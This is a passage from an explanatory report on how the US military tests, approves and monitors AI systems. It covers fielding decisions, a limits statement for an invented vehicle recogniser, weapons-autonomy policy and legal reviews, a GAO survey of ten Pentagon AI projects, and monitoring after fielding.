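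In May the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract for sifting data and helping with decisions, five times the value of a deal from the previous September, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). After a public split with Anthropic, the Pentagon was also arranging for several companies to run their models on its classified networks. Federal News Network's commentary on those deals, *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), favours open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. This helps testers, who can freeze a version, repeat a test exactly and keep their questions secret from the vendor.

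Agents have entered administrative work too. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) describes their influence on what the Pentagon's counter-drone task force plans to buy. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which a company alleges that the Army used AI inappropriately in awarding a contract. The lawsuit suggests that staff work can have large consequences even when no weapon is involved, though an allegation isn't evidence that the model made a mistake.

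These purchases and launches are evidence of demand, but they show little about how well language models perform in war. The accuracy figures for Maven described earlier don't help much, because they measured how well it identified objects. The Air Force's DASH planning experiments are more relevant. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team worked on them, said they were meant to find out whether AI was ready, how much more development companies' tools needed, and how good the AI was. He told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, that all the hypotheses had proved true, with varying degrees of improvement. But the planning problems were experimental, and good results on them can't show how the same software would perform when given false reports by a real enemy.

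Pentagon guidance issued in October 2026 may help buyers get more information from vendors. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that buyers can ask for details of a language model's training and evaluations, depending on its use and risk. The guidance concerns truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so a vendor could satisfy it without showing that its model can plan a convoy. It also may not cover command systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), the White House memorandum behind the guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the same rules to them where practicable.

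## Deciding whether to field, and on what conditions

An official must decide whether forces should get a system, weighing the test results along with the system's price, the enemy and the current way of doing the job. The official has options besides approving or rejecting the system.

### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The system is no better than the present method, and no affordable repair is in sight | A fair comparison with the present method, and a cause that the developers cannot remove |
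| Fix and retest | Testers know why the system fails, and waiting does little harm | A diagnosed cause, new test images, and regression tests after the repair |
| Field to a few units | The main doubts concern operators or the enemy, and a hidden fault would do little harm | Good results in ordinary conditions, a way to switch the system off, and an end date |
| Field with limits | The system works in some conditions, and crews can tell when they have left them | Separate results for each condition, and a trial in which crews keep to the limits |
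| Field fully | The system works throughout its envelope, and units will give up the old method | Pass marks met in every required condition, an operational test with typical users, and a plan for monitoring |

Missing a pass mark is not enough reason to reject a system, because the present method may be worse. In the running example, analysts working alone find 60 per cent of vehicles. If the invented recogniser has a recall of 0.80 and analysts accept 95 per cent of its correct flags, together they find 76 per cent. If the unit rejected the recogniser for falling short of the 0.85 pass mark, it would find 16 fewer vehicles in every hundred. Rejection is easier to defend if, for example, the drone's camera records too little detail for any model to tell a military truck from a farm lorry.

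Fielding a system with limits on its use works only if crews can tell when they are approaching a limit. A pilot can read the altitude from an instrument, but no instrument shows when the terrain has stopped resembling the system's training images. To test a limit on snow, the team could give twelve crews a mission in which snow starts falling halfway through, and count how many change their procedure. If only four do, the team can't rely on crews to follow the limit.

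The official also needs to ask how strong the evidence behind a "pass" is. Suppose the recogniser flags the vehicle in 348 of 400 woodland images, a recall of 0.87. A recogniser whose true recall was exactly 0.85 would do at least that well about one time in seven. To be 95 per cent confident that the true recall is above 0.85, the official would need a score of 0.87 on about 770 images. Whether to collect the other 370 depends on whether a worse result would change the decision.

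The time of year can matter as much as the test score. If the recogniser's only serious weakness is in snow and the decision falls in April, the unit can have it for the summer, and the developers can photograph snow when winter comes. In November, the same weakness is a good reason to delay, at least for units in the north.

### A limits statement for the invented recogniser

A decision to field with limits is useful to a crew only if the limits reach the crew. One page is enough for the recogniser. All of its contents are invented:

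| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 7, with its present camera, compression software and flagging threshold |
| Approved use | Marking still images for an analyst to check; not choosing targets for a weapon |
| Tested envelope | Daylight, 200 to 600 metres, blur up to 2.5 pixels; open ground, woodland and towns in clear weather and rain; open ground and woodland in snow |
| Results | Recall of 0.93 on open ground, 0.89 on open ground in snow, 0.87 in woodland and 0.88 in towns; false alarms on 2 per cent of empty images |
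| Known failures | Recall of 0.63 in snowy woodland; many misses above 3 pixels of blur; striped netting hides most trucks |
| Untested conditions | Towns in snow, fog, darkness, coast, high mountains, motorcycles, towed guns |
| Fallback | In snowy woodland, an analyst searches every image before looking at the flags. Software marks images over the blur limit as unsearched, and the crew flies again |
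| Changes that require a retest | A new model version or threshold; a new camera or compression software; a new region or use; a new enemy countermeasure; four or more misses in a weekly audit of 1,000 unflagged images |
| Expiry | Six months from signature, unless the named officer renews it |

The statement lists known failures and untested conditions separately because a crew should treat them differently. The crew knows roughly how many vehicles the recogniser misses in snowy woodland, but not how it performs in fog, where it might do well or flag every hedge as a vehicle. The original requirement allowed up to 6 pixels of blur, so the programme office also has to decide whether to accept a limit of 2.5 pixels or send the recogniser back.

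As a fallback in snowy woodland, analysts can check the flags and also search the images without them. Analysts who rely on the flags alone find 0.63 × 0.95, or 60 per cent, of the vehicles there. If analysts searching without the flags also find 60 per cent, and the two kinds of miss are independent, doing both finds 1 − (0.40 × 0.40), or 84 per cent. That meets the commander's goal of eight in ten and takes about four hours for 500 images. The real figure would probably be lower, since a truck under snow-covered branches is hard for both the analysts and the system to detect.

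The unit has to keep this page, like the red team's findings, from the enemy. But if commanders classify it too highly for drone crews to read, the crews cannot follow it.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The recogniser only flags images, so it is not a weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. Connecting it to a munition that attacked whatever it flagged would bring it under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice.

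The first review comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They look at the design and the test plans. The second comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. By then the programme must have trained operators, a legal review, and results from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts.

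A bad design is easier to correct at the early review, when the programme office can still add a switch-off command or require access to the model in the contract. By the review before fielding, the same officials may face a finished weapon, a unit waiting for it and a factory set up to build it.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That may mean deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a human need not approve every shot, though people often describe the directive that way. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more instructions. Testers can check whether it does so, but it is much harder to set a pass mark for "appropriate" judgment.

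Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing or legal review. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, has roughly this role, so an exempt system is not necessarily low-risk. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent.

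If a weapon's behaviour changes, for instance because it has gone on learning, the directive requires testers to check again that the weapon works as intended and has kept its safety features. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither act sets a standard of performance.

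DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing, the source of the independent test set described earlier, covers more than weapons and could apply to the recogniser. It sets out how testers should gather evidence, but others decide whether to field the system. Neither the manual nor the directive is a statute, so Hegseth's waiver board could in principle set aside parts of them. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with that strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

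### Legal reviews, Britain and NATO

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its policy requires legal reviews of new weapons, and Directive 3000.09 calls for one at each of its two stages.

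Lawyers ask, among other things, whether forces can aim the weapon at a particular military target. For a shell, that depends on how far shots scatter. For a weapon with a learned model, it depends on error rates in particular conditions, so the lawyers need the testers' results. Suppose a munition uses the recogniser and attacks 2 per cent of the civilian lorries it encounters. It would attack about ten a day on a road that carries 500 of them daily, but in an empty desert it might rarely encounter one. A legal opinion is therefore of little use unless it states the place and the expected traffic. Retraining can change the 2 per cent rate, which makes both the opinion and the test report out of date.

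Britain's rules cover military AI whether or not it is in a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how the ministry published five ethical principles in 2022 and, in 2024, JSP 936, which gives more detailed directives for AI across defence. The recogniser would therefore fall under JSP 936 even though it never fires at anything. An ethics panel with members from inside and outside the ministry has advised it since 2021.

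NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021. The reliability principle is that each application should have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout the system's life. Another is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO does not license its members' weapons, so each country decides what evidence satisfies the principles. If a British and an American unit shared the recogniser, each would probably need its own approval, though both could use the same limits statement.

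### Two diagnoses of the gap

Even with this many rules, an official can still approve a system on the wrong evidence. Two papers explain why but disagree about what is at fault.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the technology readiness levels the Pentagon uses to rate a technology's maturity are a poor measure for AI. The levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operations. The scale suits hardware, but an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The invented recogniser, for example, could reach level 7 by performing well for a week over open ground in July. The levels also don't measure the quality of the data or whether operators trust the system.

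They would add five criteria, and a system would have to meet a minimum in each:

| Criterion | Question for the recogniser |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Does it stay within its task and the commander's rules? |
| Justified confidence | Do the tests support the trust that analysts will place in it? |
| Governance | Who controls new versions, and who can switch it off? |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test images match the mission? |
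| Human readiness | Have analysts learned when to doubt it? |

Requiring a minimum score on each criterion stops a high score on one from hiding a low score on another, just as a separate pass mark for woodland does. Choosing the minimums is the hard part. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass on alignment if extensive testing shows no violations of certain constraints. By the zero-failure formula, 299 tests without a violation support only an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the violation rate, so the criterion needs to specify how many tests count as extensive. Browne and Bailey concede that alignment is partly a matter of judgment and that complete assurance of it is arguably impossible.

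In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) think the Pentagon has much of the guidance it needs but keeps it in the wrong place. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. Its planning phase produces documents such as a test strategy, and its execution phase delivers software in short cycles. They followed two hypothetical programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, through the planning phase. At each step they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what the AI programme needed.

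The pathway handled frequent releases and cybersecurity well, but it gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing model versions, deciding when to retrain, and dealing with drift, which is a decline in performance as conditions move away from the training data. Other documents fill some of these gaps. Lugo and Davis list 20 that a programme office may need, and the five devoted to AI are all classed as supplemental. An office that follows only the core instructions can therefore complete all its paperwork without recording what would trigger a retest. Their list omits Manual 5000.101, so it may understate the available guidance on testing, but the manual is one more separate document and hardly weakens their complaint.

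They propose adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and new entries to documents that programmes already have to write. This looks easier to carry out than a new readiness scale, because a blank box headed "retraining triggers" prompts people to ask about retraining at the right moment. But the box would not help an official judge the quality of the answer, which is the problem Browne and Bailey are trying to solve. Both papers rely on policy and argument, and neither compares real programmes that used its proposed remedy with programmes that did not.

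### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by Congress's auditors, the GAO, on 14 October 2026, provides some evidence from real programmes. It reviews what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. A May 2021 memorandum set out six basic tenets for this, on matters such as oversight and testing, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Besides the five armed services, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, these included intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents. The main answers were:

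| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine yes |

The six offices that had identified risks may simply have looked harder than the other four, so the first answer is easy to misread. A list of known risks is more useful for a fielding decision than a report that none were identified, unless that report comes with a record of a serious search.

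The answers about requirements and monitoring are more worrying. Testers measure a system against its requirements, so a system can pass every test without monitoring or a way to switch it off if these were never required. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets have limited force. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she told NPR in a story that KJZZ carried as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. That supports Lugo and Davis's diagnosis, since programme offices tend to do what their mandatory documents require.

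GAO cautioned that the ten projects surveyed cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Some projects were at an early stage, when it is more forgivable not to know about later monitoring. The respondents were describing their own work, and they answered before the January 2026 strategy. None of the questions above measures a system's accuracy. The survey shows that some projects lacked safeguards on paper, but they may have been better or worse in practice.

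Bot Mutiny reports two survey comments that bear directly on testing. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many military models have to run. An Air Force respondent said companies gave too little information about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, which is an example from a real programme of the contract problem described earlier.

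GAO also examined the Responsible AI Division, which officials said was meant to speed adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, or one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during that period that more collaboration could have eased.

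GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. By 22 October the department had carried out neither, but eight days is too short a time to judge it by. It is harder to explain why the department agreed to fix the staff shortage when officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

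Hegseth responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that staffing and committee cycles that take months or years are themselves a danger. He has a point about committees, and more frequent council meetings will not by themselves find a truck that a system missed. But GAO's findings do not suggest that heavy review was holding these projects back, since in several of them nobody had yet written down what the review should check.

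A separate GAO report on weapons testing in general found that thorough testing and speed need not conflict. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the report compared Pentagon policies with practices at leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' comments throughout. The policies for urgent purchases and software included some of these practices, but those for major weapons, which take most of the money, largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected one, on formalising input from users, because it thought its existing policy already covered this.

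### Cuts to the independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the last check before a major weapon enters full production, and by law the director's judgment goes to Congress as well as the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from about 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He also ended the office's support from contractors, who had done much of its technical analysis.

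He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no law required, and that these were slowing weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

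The cut saves about as much as the Army estimated it would spend on testing one missile programme, and much less than the $1.8 billion the Pentagon spent on the failed Sergeant York gun. The office would have to prevent only a few such failures to repay its old budget. The department can reply that the services still run their own operational tests, so the cut removes only a second opinion.

In 1987, the office blamed a staff shortage for its copied reports. The cut has halved its staff, but it still has a legal duty to judge whether testing was adequate. Because learned models also need fresh judgment after each retraining, the office will find it harder to do more than read what the services send.

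In September 2026, Reed and two other senators wrote that recent events had made them more concerned that the department was putting rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees rapid adoption and effective governance as compatible. He told Military Times that Responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI", because operators also learn a system's strengths and limits through testing.

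### Safeguards and monitoring after fielding

A runtime safeguard checks a system while it is working and steps in when something looks wrong. The recogniser's blur meter is one. A weapon might have a boundary it cannot cross or a timer that ends its search. Safeguards are usually simpler than the model they watch, so testers can examine them more thoroughly, but they still make mistakes. If 10 per cent of the 25,000 images that arrive each day are too blurred and the meter catches 95 per cent of those, 125 bad images a day still reach the recogniser. Testers also have to count the good images the meter rejects, because crews who keep having to fly again will look for a way to turn the meter off.

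Monitoring checks for changes over weeks or months. The easiest method is to compare incoming images with the test images. If a third of this week's pictures contain snow and almost none of the test pictures did, the unit is operating in conditions the tests barely covered. Software can detect this without anyone labelling an image, but the comparison doesn't show whether the recogniser is making more mistakes.

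Finding mistakes takes people. Analysts open the flagged images, so they notice false alarms quickly. They do not open the others, so misses stay hidden unless someone audits a sample. Suppose one image in 100 shows a vehicle, as before, and auditors search 1,000 unflagged images each week, which takes about eight hours:

| True recall | Missed vehicles expected in the audit | Chance of finding four or more |
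|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 59% |

The limits statement requires a retest at four misses. Even if the auditors spot every vehicle, a fall in recall from 0.85 to 0.60 would fail to trigger a retest in about two weeks out of five, and there would be a false alarm about once every 14 weeks. A test before fielding with 400 known targets would show the same difference beyond reasonable doubt in an afternoon. Monitoring cannot replace earlier tests, mainly because targets in the field are rare and nobody knows where they all are.

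The unit can better track the system's recall by photographing its own trucks, whose positions it already knows. A hundred such pictures a week would reveal a large fall in recall, though not one that affects only enemy vehicle models or enemy camouflage.

Monitoring also needs a baseline from earlier tests. If the recogniser flags 200 images one day instead of the usual 280, the enemy may have moved away or the recogniser may be failing to detect some of the vehicles. Staff who know how recall varies with snow, height and blur can check the most likely causes first. Without those test results, they know little more than that the number of flagged images fell. With a weapon, the first sign of a fault may be an attack on the wrong target, which cannot be undone.

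Monitoring after fielding shows how a system performs at scale and against a real enemy. The 200 teams process about 750,000 images a month, far more than any test, so failures too rare for a test team to encounter will occur many times. Those failures will be useful only if an analyst can report one quickly and the software saves the image, the model version and the conditions. Monitoring is also the only way to see a new countermeasure at work. Respondents for three projects in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs, so those projects had left out evidence that testing before fielding cannot supply.

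When an alarm goes off, the unit needs an option other than waiting for the developers. It can switch to the fallback, or return to the previous model version if that version is still installed and still has a valid limits statement. The team should rehearse both before fielding. A unit that gave up its second analysts two years earlier may no longer have anyone who can search 500 images by eye.
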